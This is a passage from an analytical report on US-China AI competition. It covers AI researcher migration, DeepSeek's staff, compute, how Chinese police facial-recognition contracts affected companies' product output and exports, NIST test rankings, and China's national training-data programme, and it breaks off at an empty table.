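The best-known count comes from MacroPolo, the now-closed think tank where Sheehan compared the two countries' data. Its staff treated people with papers at NeurIPS, a yearly conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions, as the world's leading researchers. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* explains that they drew 186 papers at random from the 2022 conference and looked up all 867 authors on LinkedIn and personal websites. They recorded each author's current employer and the countries where the author earned a first degree and highest graduate degree, using the country of the first degree as a stand-in for origin.

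MacroPolo put the margin of error at seven percentage points. The margin depends more on the number of papers than on the number of authors, because co-authors often work in the same place. The count leaves out engineers who keep clusters running, people who label data, and researchers whose employers don't let them publish.

### The NeurIPS counts from 2019 to 2025

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) compared the 2019 and 2022 conferences. The Economist later applied the same method to 600 papers from December 2025, which had almost 4,000 authors. The table also draws on Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). The 2022 figure for American first degrees comes from *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*.

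| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | About 50% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | About 18% | 12% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 37% | 58% | 68% |

Two changes contributed about equally to China's gain. Its universities educated 1.7 times as large a share of the authors in 2025 as in 2019, and those graduates were 1.8 times as likely to work in China. Multiplying the two shares for each year shows that people who both studied and worked in China rose from 11% of all authors in 2019 to 34% in 2025, so almost all the authors at Chinese institutions had also graduated from Chinese universities.

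The rest of the world's share of jobs barely changed, from 30% in 2019 to 31% in 2025, so China gained almost exactly what the United States lost. Elsewhere, the main change MacroPolo found was in India, where a fifth of Indian-educated authors worked in 2022, up from almost none in 2019.

China's five-point lead over the United States in 2025 is uncertain, because a sample of 600 papers has a margin of error of about four points on each country's share. The changes since 2019 are far too large to be explained by sampling error. The Economist calculated that leading researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028 if the trend continued. But the decline in the American share has already slowed, from 17 points between 2019 and 2022 to 10 points in the next three years.

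The number of researchers at American institutions who publish at NeurIPS has probably grown, even though their share has fallen. The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and more than 5,000 in 2025, and the average paper had more authors. Scaling up the two samples suggests that author credits rose from roughly 3,200 to 11,000 at American institutions and from roughly 600 to 13,000 at Chinese ones. These totals count someone with two papers twice. The growth also makes NeurIPS authorship less exclusive than it was in 2019.

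### Other counts, and the people they miss

Results from ICLR, another leading conference, suggest that China's lead does not extend to the most highly rated papers. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) found that Chinese institutions had about 40% of author affiliations on ordinary papers in April 2026 and American ones about 30%. Among the 4% of papers that the organisers chose for a talk, the shares were reversed. Such totals also depend on whether Hong Kong is counted as part of China. An analysis covered in The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) gave Hong Kong 7.7% of the conference's papers, and including them raises China's share in that analysis above half.

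The gap between the United States and China has also narrowed in highly cited research. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), American institutions contributed to 64 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 and 46 of those of 2024. The number for Chinese institutions rose from 33 to 41.

All these counts probably understate the American position, because the leading companies publish less than they used to. Companies contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 and only six in 2024. Yet they produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). The report counted 59 notable models from the United States and 35 from China. A professor who leaves Stanford for OpenAI may stop appearing in the conference data. Chinese researchers who join secretive American laboratories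 also disappear from it, so the 68% figure for Chinese graduates working in China is probably too high. The Economist adds that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, which gives them a stronger reason to submit.

The AI Index also estimates how many researchers move between countries, using a database of authors and inventors that leaves out China. It lists 220,520 people in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Net arrivals in the United States, averaged over 12 months, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Stanford HAI's summary describes an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of researchers moving to the country, but the measure is arrivals minus departures, so more departures could explain some of the fall. The summary also states that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, which data without China can't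 establish.

### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek's papers show how far a Chinese company can get with people trained in China. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a public database of scholarly work, to trace the 223 people named on the company's first five papers. They found past or present employers and universities for 201 of them. Of these, 111 (55%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and 49 (24%) had been at an American one. Most of the 49 had spent just one year there.

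In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added the papers on V3.2 and V4.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| People named | 223 | 356 |
| With known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Some of these people are not researchers. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 148 contributors under research and engineering, 30 under data annotation and 17 under business and compliance.

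Some of the career histories are probably also wrong, because many Chinese people share the same name in Latin letters and a database can easily merge their records. The 2025 study places some DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and at a drug company. It also shows Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moving back and forth between China and the United States, which doesn't fit his known career in Hangzhou. Merging records adds countries to a career, so the true share who never left China may be higher than 54%. It also adds citations, which weakens the finding that the 80 people with American experience were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each.

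Foreign degrees seem to have been even rarer among the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1. The Economist found that none of them had a degree from outside China.

DeepSeek has lost few of these people so far. The V4 report marks 10 of its nearly 300 authors as having left, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026), though Chinese press reports say at least five core researchers have left since mid-2025.

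### Chinese researchers in the United States

Zegart and Johnston concluded that American institutions train researchers who then take their skills back to China. Their sample can't show how common this is, because it consists of people who wrote papers for a company in Hangzhou. It therefore leaves out almost all Chinese researchers who trained in the United States and stayed there.

Sheehan and Zhuang, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, tracked the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and were working or studying at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. With only 100 people, chance could shift the 87% by about seven points either way. The result is close to the older pattern, in which nine in ten Chinese citizens who completed AI doctorates in the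 United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years, according to a Georgetown University study cited in The New York Times' *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*

The ten who moved to China included some very influential people. Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to found Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models. Another also founded a company, two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. Simply counting departures treats Yang the same as a student who returned to an ordinary job.

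Everyone in the Carnegie sample was already in the United States by 2019, so it excludes those who came later or never came. The Economist found that the share of Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. Together the studies suggest that established researchers have mostly stayed, while younger ones are more likely to go home or never leave.

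American developers still rely heavily on the Chinese researchers who stayed. About 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions in 2025 had a Chinese first degree, as many as had an American one. According to a leaked list, half of the founding staff of Meta's superintelligence laboratory were from China. The share was lower at OpenAI, where The Economist found that 15% of the 483 people credited on GPT-5 had a Chinese degree, though those credited included marketing and design staff. In a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, Simon (2026) argues that Americans worry too much about training China's talent and too little about losing the benefit of those who stay.

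### Pay, visas and travel limits

The highest pay is in the United States. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Chinese offers are smaller but go to more people. The state's Qiming Plan offers returning scientists salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), plus research grants and help with housing. Chinese companies also recruit directly. Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou all had stands at NeurIPS in 2025 to attract Chinese graduates of American universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

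US policy has made staying less attractive. From 2018 onwards, Sheehan and Zhuang write, there were visa delays and proposals to ban Chinese students. They cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt the government had racially profiled them. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China. That September President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners. Recent returnees told The Economist that China's job market and being near their families had outweighed the long hours and fierce competition there.

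China has also begun to restrict departures. In early 2026 officials started to limit foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Rules that took effect on 15 September let the authorities bar people from leaving if they consider them a danger to the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed permission even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Officials had become more worried about losing people and technology after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion. Beijing later forced Meta to undo the deal.

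These limits may keep the people they cover from leaving, but they could also drive others away. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious researchers might leave early in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission. Chinese researchers in California who are thinking of going home also have to consider whether they could leave again.

### Compute as a reason to move

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so they have a reason to go where the chips are. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang argued in November 2026 that Chinese researchers move to the United States for higher salaries, talented colleagues and much greater access to compute. He put American compute at about seven times China's. Chinese institutions employ slightly more NeurIPS authors, so his figure implies roughly eight times as much compute per author in the United States (7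 × 37 ÷ 32).

Companies hold far more of this compute than universities do, which gives professors a reason to move to industry. Of the 87 researchers who stayed in the United States, 41 now work for companies, and Sheehan and Zhuang note that many of them had moved there from universities. Compute can also influence which company a researcher joins. One doctoral student told KrASIA of a rumour that Microsoft's researchers in Beijing couldn't use the same cloud services as those in the United States. If that was true, he said, it made more sense to join a Chinese company straight away.

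Researchers and compute therefore tend to concentrate in the same companies. Success brings developers money for more chips and higher salaries, which help them succeed again. A laboratory without chips struggles to enter this cycle, however good its staff.

However, access to compute has not outweighed all other influences on where researchers work. The share of Chinese-educated authors working in China rose from 58% to 68% between 2022 and 2025, while export controls were limiting Chinese companies' access to chips. Access to compute seems to matter most to the few researchers American companies most want to hire. Most of China's graduates can find interesting work at home, and DeepSeek's record suggests that a few hundred of them can do a great deal with limited compute.

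### AI systems that do research

AI systems now do some of the work that developers hire researchers to do. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that they used its model Claude in about 60% of their work and that it made them about 50% more productive. More than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and test programs, had found an improvement that cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. Models have become much more capable since then.

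If software can do a researcher's job, research depends less on headcount and more on compute, because the software runs on chips. In October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. It expected the intern to run on hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

Faster research work does not speed up everything, since a project also has to wait for its training runs. If AI does a share f of a project's work s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by:

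1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose coding and analysis take 60% of a project's time and training runs take the other 40%. If AI makes coding and analysis ten times as fast, the project finishes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if they took no time, it would finish only 2.5 times as fast. To speed it up further, the laboratory would need more chips to shorten the runs, or researchers with a better sense of which runs are worth doing. Companies might therefore need fewer researchers in total and still pay more for the best ones.

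Automated research would reduce the value of China's large supply of graduates and increase the value of America's chips. Chinese developers could probably run similar systems within a year, since their best models are only months behind. But on Wang's figure, they would have about a seventh as much compute as American developers.

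## Police contracts and China's facial-recognition companies

Chinese companies that won police contracts in cities with many surveillance cameras went on to release more commercial software than those that won contracts in places with fewer cameras. This is the best evidence that surveillance data has helped a country's AI industry, but it concerns facial recognition, a task for which police records are unusually well suited. None of the best-known facial-recognition companies has since produced a frontier model.

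### How police data can improve a commercial product

A facial-recognition model converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers, often a few hundred of them. Training adjusts the model so that pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give different ones. One common method uses three pictures at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else, and reduces this loss:

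loss = max(0, d(same) − d(different) + m)

Here d(same) is the distance between the lists for two pictures of one person, d(different) is the distance between the lists for two different people, and m is a margin the developer chooses. The loss falls to zero once the lists for the two people are far enough apart. A developer therefore needs several pictures of each person, preferably from different angles and in different light, and must know which pictures show the same person.

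Police forces hold registers of named photographs and street-camera footage of the same residents on many occasions. Chinese police forces hire private companies to process this material, which lets the companies' engineers train models on it. A company can then reuse the data, or a model trained on it, in a product that tracks shoppers through a store.

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) gives the example of a city police department in Heilongjiang province, in north-east China, that hired an AI company in August 2018 to expand its identity system. The contract called for software that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

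A police contract could also hinder a company's commercial work. Engineers building a system for the police can't spend the same hours on a product for shops, and a company with plenty of police video may stop collecting its own data. But the engineers may also learn to manage very large datasets, which helps with any product. The overall effect could be positive, zero or negative, so the three economists set out to measure it.

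### How the economists compared companies

The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, nearly the whole industry, and collected almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of these, 28,023 were between facial-recognition firms and public security agencies, mostly police forces but also border control and some offices that run city monitoring systems. Only about 1,100 of the firms won any government contract.

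The economists could not see how much data each contract gave a company, so they estimated it from cameras. For each prefecture, an administrative area that usually covers a city and the surrounding countryside, they divided the number of high-resolution cameras that public bodies had already bought by the population. They called a contract data-rich if the prefecture awarding it had more cameras per person than the median at the time, and data-scarce otherwise. They used cameras per person rather than the total number because a dense network films the same face many times.

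The researchers measured output using the register on which Chinese companies have to record new software and major upgrades. They labelled 13,000 products by hand and used them to train a neural network, which sorted the rest into products for commercial, government or general use. As a check, they compared the register with the share prospectus of Megvii, one of the largest firms, and found that it contained all 103 releases Megvii had listed.

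Economists call the comparison they made a triple-differences design. It works as follows:

1. Count each company's products before and after its first police contract. Comparing a company with itself removes permanent differences between companies, such as better founders.
2. Subtract the change that was common to the industry over the same months. This removes the effect of national subsidies, cheaper cameras and anything else that helped every company.
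3. Compare what is left for companies with data-rich contracts and companies with data-scarce ones. Both groups had won police work, so this removes the benefits that come with any police contract.

All of this fits in one equation:

y = company + period + β + δ × rich

Here y is the number of products a company has released so far, and the company and period terms account for the first two steps. β is the change in y that follows any first police contract. "Rich" equals 1 for a data-rich contract and 0 for a data-scarce one, so δ is the extra output associated with more police data. The economists estimated β and δ separately for each half-year before and after the contract, using at most 919 firms, 387 with a data-rich first contract and 532 with a data-scarce one.

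### Output after data-rich and data-scarce contracts

Three years after their first contract, companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products and 2.9 more government products than companies with data-scarce contracts.

| Products released by three years after the contract | Commercial | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Gain after a data-scarce contract | 5.8 | 5.6 |
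| Extra gain after a data-rich contract | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Total gain after a data-rich contract | 7.7 | 8.5 |

Both kinds of output rose, so police work did not crowd out commercial work. The 1.9 extra commercial products (95% range about 0.8 to 2.9) amount to a 20.2% increase on the level before the contract. Beraja and colleagues report a 51.9% increase in government products, but their summary table shows an average of 7.8 government products before the contract, and the 2.9 extra government products are only 37% of that. It is therefore safer to rely on the number of products than on the percentage.

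The commercial gain after data-scarce contracts was about three-quarters as large as the gain after data-rich ones. Income, experience and new customers could explain that much of the gain, but so could data, since even a police force with few cameras has some. From this comparison, the economists can attribute only the remaining quarter to differences in the amount of data.

The effect was large for an individual company but small for the industry. If each of the 387 firms with data-rich contracts released 1.9 extra products, the total would be roughly 700. The firms in the study had registered about 47,000 commercial products, not counting those the contract winners released after their first contract, so the extra products make up at most 1.5%. A few of them may have been very important, but the register can't show which.

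### Explanations other than data

The economists tested several other explanations for the extra commercial output, such as better companies winning the data-rich contracts, or those contracts differing from data-scarce ones in ways besides data. The extra output remained in every test.

| Possible explanation | How the economists tested it |
|---|---|
| Better companies won the data-rich contracts | Controlled for age, capital, funding rounds and earlier software |
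| Data-rich contracts paid more, involved different tasks or came from richer places | Controlled for contract value, the wording of the contract and local income |
| The contract improved the company's reputation | Looked only at subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract through another subsidiary |
| The company had political connections | Left out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, then contracts from each firm's home province |
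| The company learned to handle large datasets | Controlled for the data-management software it had made before the contract |

The reputation test looks at subsidiaries whose parent company had already worked for the government. Customers already know the parent, so another contract adds little to the firm's reputation, but the subsidiary still gets access to new data. If reputation had caused the effect, the effect should have shrunk sharply in this group.

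Company quality is harder to rule out as an explanation. The winners of data-rich contracts were on average two and a half years older than the winners of data-scarce ones and had already made 27 products, compared with 21. The main evidence against this explanation is that the two groups' output followed similar paths before the contracts, but that evidence is imprecise. Two years before the contract, the estimated difference was 0.6 products, with a margin of error of about one product either way, so the economists could have missed a moderate difference.

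The economists also give conflicting figures for the firms' capital. In the summary table, winners of data-rich contracts have more capital, at $35 million against $20 million, but in a footnote they have far less, at $13 million against $61 million. This matters because the economists use the footnote to argue that differences between firms do not explain one of their supporting results.

Bidding provides some indirect evidence that companies wanted the data. More firms bid for data-rich contracts, and their bids were lower. A company might accept a lower price to get access to video, but it might also do so to win its first customer in a large city.

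Follow-on work is another possible explanation. A police force that has bought many cameras probably goes on to buy more software, and Beraja and colleagues deliberately count the results of later contracts as part of the effect of the first. Some companies may therefore have produced more simply because they had a bigger customer, which would explain extra government products more easily than extra commercial ones.

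### What a count of products can't measure

The economists inferred companies' access to police data from the number of cameras nearby, and never observed a company training on that data. The terms of access probably varied. One police force might let a contractor copy its video, another might keep the video on its own computers and let the contractor take only the trained model, and a third might forbid both. The economists treat the first two cases as equivalent, since the company can build a commercial product either way. Some companies clearly did get data, since the founder of a leading Chinese AI firm said in 2019 that the government was the biggest source of data for firms of its kind.

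The comparison also leaves out photographs with names attached, which may be the most valuable data. Because China has a national identity system, police in different cities have similar access to these photographs, while the amount of video they have varies with the number of cameras. The study therefore can't measure how much companies gained from the database of 1.4 billion citizen photographs that Allison and Schmidt emphasised. If those photographs helped every police contractor equally, government data as a whole was worth more than 1.9 products.

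Product counts don't measure accuracy. A small program that counts pedestrians at a crossing adds as much to the total as a new face-matching system. The economists got similar results when they counted only new products and major upgrades. They also found an increase in software for video, which is harder to make than software for still pictures, but they did not test any of the products. Their neural network identified the intended customer correctly only about 72% of the time, so the split between commercial and government software is imprecise.

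The comparison shows that more police data helped some Chinese companies relative to others, which supports the second and third steps of the data-advantage claim within China. Because it included only Chinese companies, it can't show that foreign rivals fell behind for lack of such data or had no substitute for it.

The result is also specific to facial recognition, where police data matches the task almost perfectly. Beraja and colleagues suggest that medical records and satellite images could work the same way, because governments hold much of the world's supply of both. The result does not apply to language models, because camera footage is of little use for them.

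### Protests and police purchases

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) next asked why police forces bought the software and whether it worked. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, public demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news, and matched them to police purchases in each prefecture and quarter.

Police bought more facial-recognition software after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police also bought more cameras. In the year after they bought the software, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks.

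Testing whether the software reduced unrest was harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. To avoid this problem, the economists used the weather, which influences whether people gather but does not depend on what the police have bought. They used a statistical program to find which combinations of 18 measures, including rain, thunder and visibility, best predicted unrest on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. They then tested whether weather favourable to unrest produced less of it where the police already had more AI.

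With all quantities in standard deviations, their estimate was:

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × police AI

In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, the effect is 0.92. One standard deviation more AI reduces it by a quarter, to 0.69. Where police had also bought many cameras, the reduction was more than half, but cameras without the software made no clear difference. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies outside the security services didn't reduce unrest either, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect well-run cities.

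The statistical evidence is moderate. The estimate narrowly misses the 5% significance threshold in the simplest version but passes it in some versions with more controls. The data comes from news reports, and a police force that is better at preventing protests may also be better at preventing coverage of them. The economists found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest, which makes censorship a less likely explanation.

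The last part of the study found that companies whose first contract came from police in a place with recent unrest released about ten more products over the next two years, a rise of 48.6%. About five of the ten were commercial. The economists think access to police data is one reason, but they did not isolate its effect here as they had in 2022. Laursen accurately writes in *China’s AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* that they "surmise" it.

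Money probably explains part of the gain. Police contractors released 5.5 more commercial products than firms that won contracts from other public bodies in the same places. When Beraja and colleagues controlled for firm size and contract value, the difference fell to 2.0, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They object that these controls are too strict, because payment is one of the ways a contract helps a company. That is fair if the question is whether police spending stimulates innovation, but it is also a reason for caution about how much the data contributed. When they used the weather to predict unrest, a smaller effect of about 1.6 commercial products did remain after the same controls.

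The economists found no sign that police contracts harmed facial-recognition firms without them, but could not check whether the boom drew engineers and investment away from other kinds of AI. That gap is important because language models became the centre of the field soon afterwards. The economists also describe the new products as mostly "micro-inventions", or small improvements to existing technology.

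### Exports of surveillance AI

Foreign sales are another way to judge the companies, because foreign buyers can choose among suppliers. In the *AI-tocracy* study, firms whose first contract came from police in a place with recent unrest were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with other government contracts there. Beraja and colleagues call this a tripling, but the starting level was very low. Only about 1% of these police contractors exported anything between 2014 and 2021. The estimate also gives more weight to firms with many subsidiaries, so it describes large corporate groups better than small ones.

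Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected international sales of surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. They started with the sources of a report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, then searched the websites and news coverage of almost 3,000 companies. Software picked out possible sales and people checked them. They found 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries.

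China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Its lead was greater in the number of countries it sold to, which included 83 of the 100 largest economies, compared with 57 for the United States. However, China accounted for only about 15% of all deals.

The economists also compared surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as lasers and aerospace equipment, to see whether China exports a lot of advanced products in general. After adjusting for distance and the size of each economy, they found that China was no more likely than other countries to export the other products to a given buyer. Its advantage in surveillance AI over that baseline was 47 percentage points, the largest of any exporter.

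The average mature democracy made 1.6 deals with Chinese sellers and 2.4 with American ones, while the average autocracy or weak democracy made 2.2 with Chinese sellers and 0.8 with American ones. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies, relative to its other advanced exports, with a wide margin of error of about 20 points either way. The estimate for the United States was close to zero. Chinese aid to the buyers did not explain the difference. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest at home.

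These results show that China sells a great deal of this technology, but they are weak evidence of its quality. Buyers also care about price, financing and whether a supplier will ask awkward questions. The economists know the value of only about 5% of the deals. Most records come from sellers' announcements, and the deals range from citywide camera systems to an Israeli product that helped Brazilian police investigate drug smugglers.

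### Standings in the NIST face-recognition tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the best-known measurements of facial-recognition accuracy. It tests developers' software on photographs the developers have not seen, mostly police mugshots and pictures from visa offices and border crossings. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, the agency has renamed the programme from the Face Recognition Vendor Test to the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, so both names appear in company announcements.

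In the one-to-one test, the software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks. In the one-to-many test, it searches for a person in a database of up to 12 million people. Searching is harder because every extra face is another chance of a mistake. If the software wrongly matched one pair of strangers in ten million, a search of 12 million faces would produce more than one false match on average. NIST (2019) requires developers to do well in the one-to-one test before they enter the one-to-many test.

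Chinese companies did very well in NIST's facial-recognition tests during the period that the police-contract studies cover. In June 2018 Yitu, a Shanghai company, came first in the one-to-one test for the second year running. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences came second and Megvii fifth, according to Biometric Update's *YITU takes top spot on NIST Facial Recognition Vendor Test leaderboard*. The Beijing company DeepGlint led in August 2020, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*.

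By 2023 Chinese companies shared the lead with foreign competitors. In NIST's one-to-many test that February, China's CloudWalk came first in four categories and SenseTime in two, but France's Idemia had the best result on the database of 12 million mugshots and Japan's NEC on photographs taken more than 12 years apart, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Megvii was still tied for first place in the one-to-one test in March 2024, according to ID Tech Wire's *Megvii, Middle Eastern Firms Crowd Top Rankings in NIST's Latest FRTE Report* (2024).

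NEC and Idemia have since done best in several of the harder tests. In November 2024, Biometric Update's *New algorithms shuffle NIST 1:N facial recognition leaderboard* reported that NEC ranked first in four one-to-many categories, including the largest mugshot search, in which Idemia came second. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the latest one-to-many test. SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026) reported that the company ranked first in most scenarios.

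The leading facial-recognition programs now differ very little in accuracy. In one category of NIST's benchmark in March 2025, the software in 11th place put the right person first in 99.93% of searches, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. In 2019, NIST attributed most of the remaining errors to ageing, facial injuries and poor pictures. Collecting more ordinary police video would do little to prevent some of these errors.

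NEC and Idemia reached this level without China's police data, which counts against the idea that only a surveillance state can provide enough data. Their success doesn't show that companies can do without government data, though, because both have long sold identity systems to governments, and that work may have given them useful photographs or experience.

The rankings are an imperfect way to compare countries. Companies choose whether to enter, and a firm that stops submitting new software will fall in the rankings even if its products improve. The test photographs are also mainly American. In a December 2019 report on nearly 200 algorithms, NIST found that many one-to-one systems wrongly matched Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, while systems from Asian developers did not show such a large gap. Training data from the right population matters, as Sheehan argued, and a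 Chinese company may do better on Chinese streets than in an American test.

### SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk after 2019

The Chinese press called SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk the "four little dragons" of AI. Their police customers gave them data, but working for the police also made it harder for them to buy American components. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu on its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology, because of their alleged part in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. It added CloudWalk in 2020.

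Only two of the four companies sold shares to the public. SenseTime raised about $740 million in Hong Kong at the end of 2021, a few weeks after the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it. CloudWalk listed in Shanghai in 2022. Yitu withdrew its application to list in 2021, and Megvii withdrew one in 2024.

Dependence on the state also became a commercial problem. Local governments ran short of money during the pandemic and the property slump that followed, and cut purchases or paid late. City-management systems brought in nearly half of SenseTime's revenue in 2021 but less than a tenth in 2023, while its total revenue fell from 4.7 billion yuan to 3.4 billion. CloudWalk's revenue fell from more than a billion yuan in 2021 to about 400 million in 2024.

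SenseTime has adapted best. It released a family of language models called SenseNova in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. In 2024 generative AI brought in about 2.4 billion of its 3.8 billion yuan in revenue, although the company lost 4.3 billion yuan. Its data centres were a useful asset. SenseTime put their capacity at 23,000 petaFLOP per second at the end of 2024. That is roughly equal to 23,000 H100s, or about ten times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, if SenseTime measured speed the way H100s are rated. It also rents computing power to other companies.

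None of the four was among the six Chinese developers that US agencies accused of distilling American models in September 2026. The list roughly indicates which Chinese language-model developers Washington takes seriously. Two of the six have leaders who came from facial-recognition companies. Yan Junjie was a vice-president of SenseTime before he founded MiniMax in 2021, and Yin Qi, a co-founder of Megvii, became chairman of StepFun in January 2026. There is no public evidence, however, that the facial-recognition industry's police data has improved Chinese companies' language models.

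## China's national programme for AI training data

China's government is trying to turn the records of state agencies and companies into training data for AI. By the end of June 2026, officials had counted about 120,000 "high-quality datasets" totalling 1,565 petabytes, roughly 20,000 times the size of an 80-terabyte text corpus used for training. It is hard to tell from these totals how useful the data is. Officials did not report a measured improvement in any model alongside the totals, and they treat good training data as scarce in their main plan.

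### Data as a factor of production

Factors of production are the basic inputs an economy needs. In 2020 the State Council, China's cabinet, added data to the traditional list of land, labour, capital and technology. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, said on its podcast in 2026 that the label makes it the government's job to build a market in which companies can get data. Governments already help companies get land and workers by keeping land registers and writing employment laws.

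Buyers in such a market lack most of what buyers of land take for granted. In Schaefer's example, a company that wants regular data on shipping container movements has no obvious place to buy it, no comparable sales to judge the price by, and no register to confirm that the seller has the right to sell it.

The National Data Administration, which the government set up in October 2023 under its main economic planning agency, is responsible for building this market. Its *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"* (2024), which 16 other agencies also signed, set a goal of doubling the scale of data trading by the end of 2026. The agencies admitted that the data supplied was of poor quality and did not circulate well. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, did not sign the plan.

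Data exchanges are the most visible part of the market. These are state-supervised marketplaces, usually run by a local government, where sellers list datasets and the exchange checks the parties and logs each sale. The first was established in the south-western city of Guiyang in 2014, and Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen now have their own. Most companies that list data on them are state-owned, according to Schaefer, which suggests that private companies see little reason to use them.

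Officials are also testing a register of rights over data, and loans secured on data. In August 2024, for example, a data-trading platform in Chongqing certified the value of a local company's data, and a bank used that value to set the interest rate on a loan of 1.3 million yuan (about $190,000). These loans are small because nobody yet knows what a bank could recover by selling a defaulting company's data.

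In October 2026 the government set up a large state-owned company, China National Data Group, to develop data resources and support AI. Its founders include the three big telephone companies and the two main electricity grid operators, and its general manager is a former deputy head of the National Data Administration, according to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026).

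### The plan for industry datasets

On 8 June 2026 the National Data Administration issued a plan devoted to AI training data. The plan defines a high-quality industry dataset as industry data that developers can use directly to build and train AI models, and that can improve the models' performance. The agency wants datasets in 19 sectors: science, manufacturing, farming, energy, transport, finance, health, education, e-commerce, human resources, culture and tourism, emergency management, weather services, environmental protection, public security, city management, housing, natural resources and social credit. It also wants them in five newer fields, including self-driving vehicles and robots.

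Public security and social credit are the sectors closest to surveillance. The Chinese term for public security also covers public safety, so that sector could include fires and industrial accidents as well as police work. Social credit is a collection of government records on whether companies and people obey regulations and pay their debts. The agency does not specify which records it wants from either sector, or whether private developers would get them.

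The agency had published a draft in April, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026). Officials changed parts of the draft before issuing the final text, which the business news outlet Yicai (2026) published.

| Subject | April draft | June text |
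|---|---|---|
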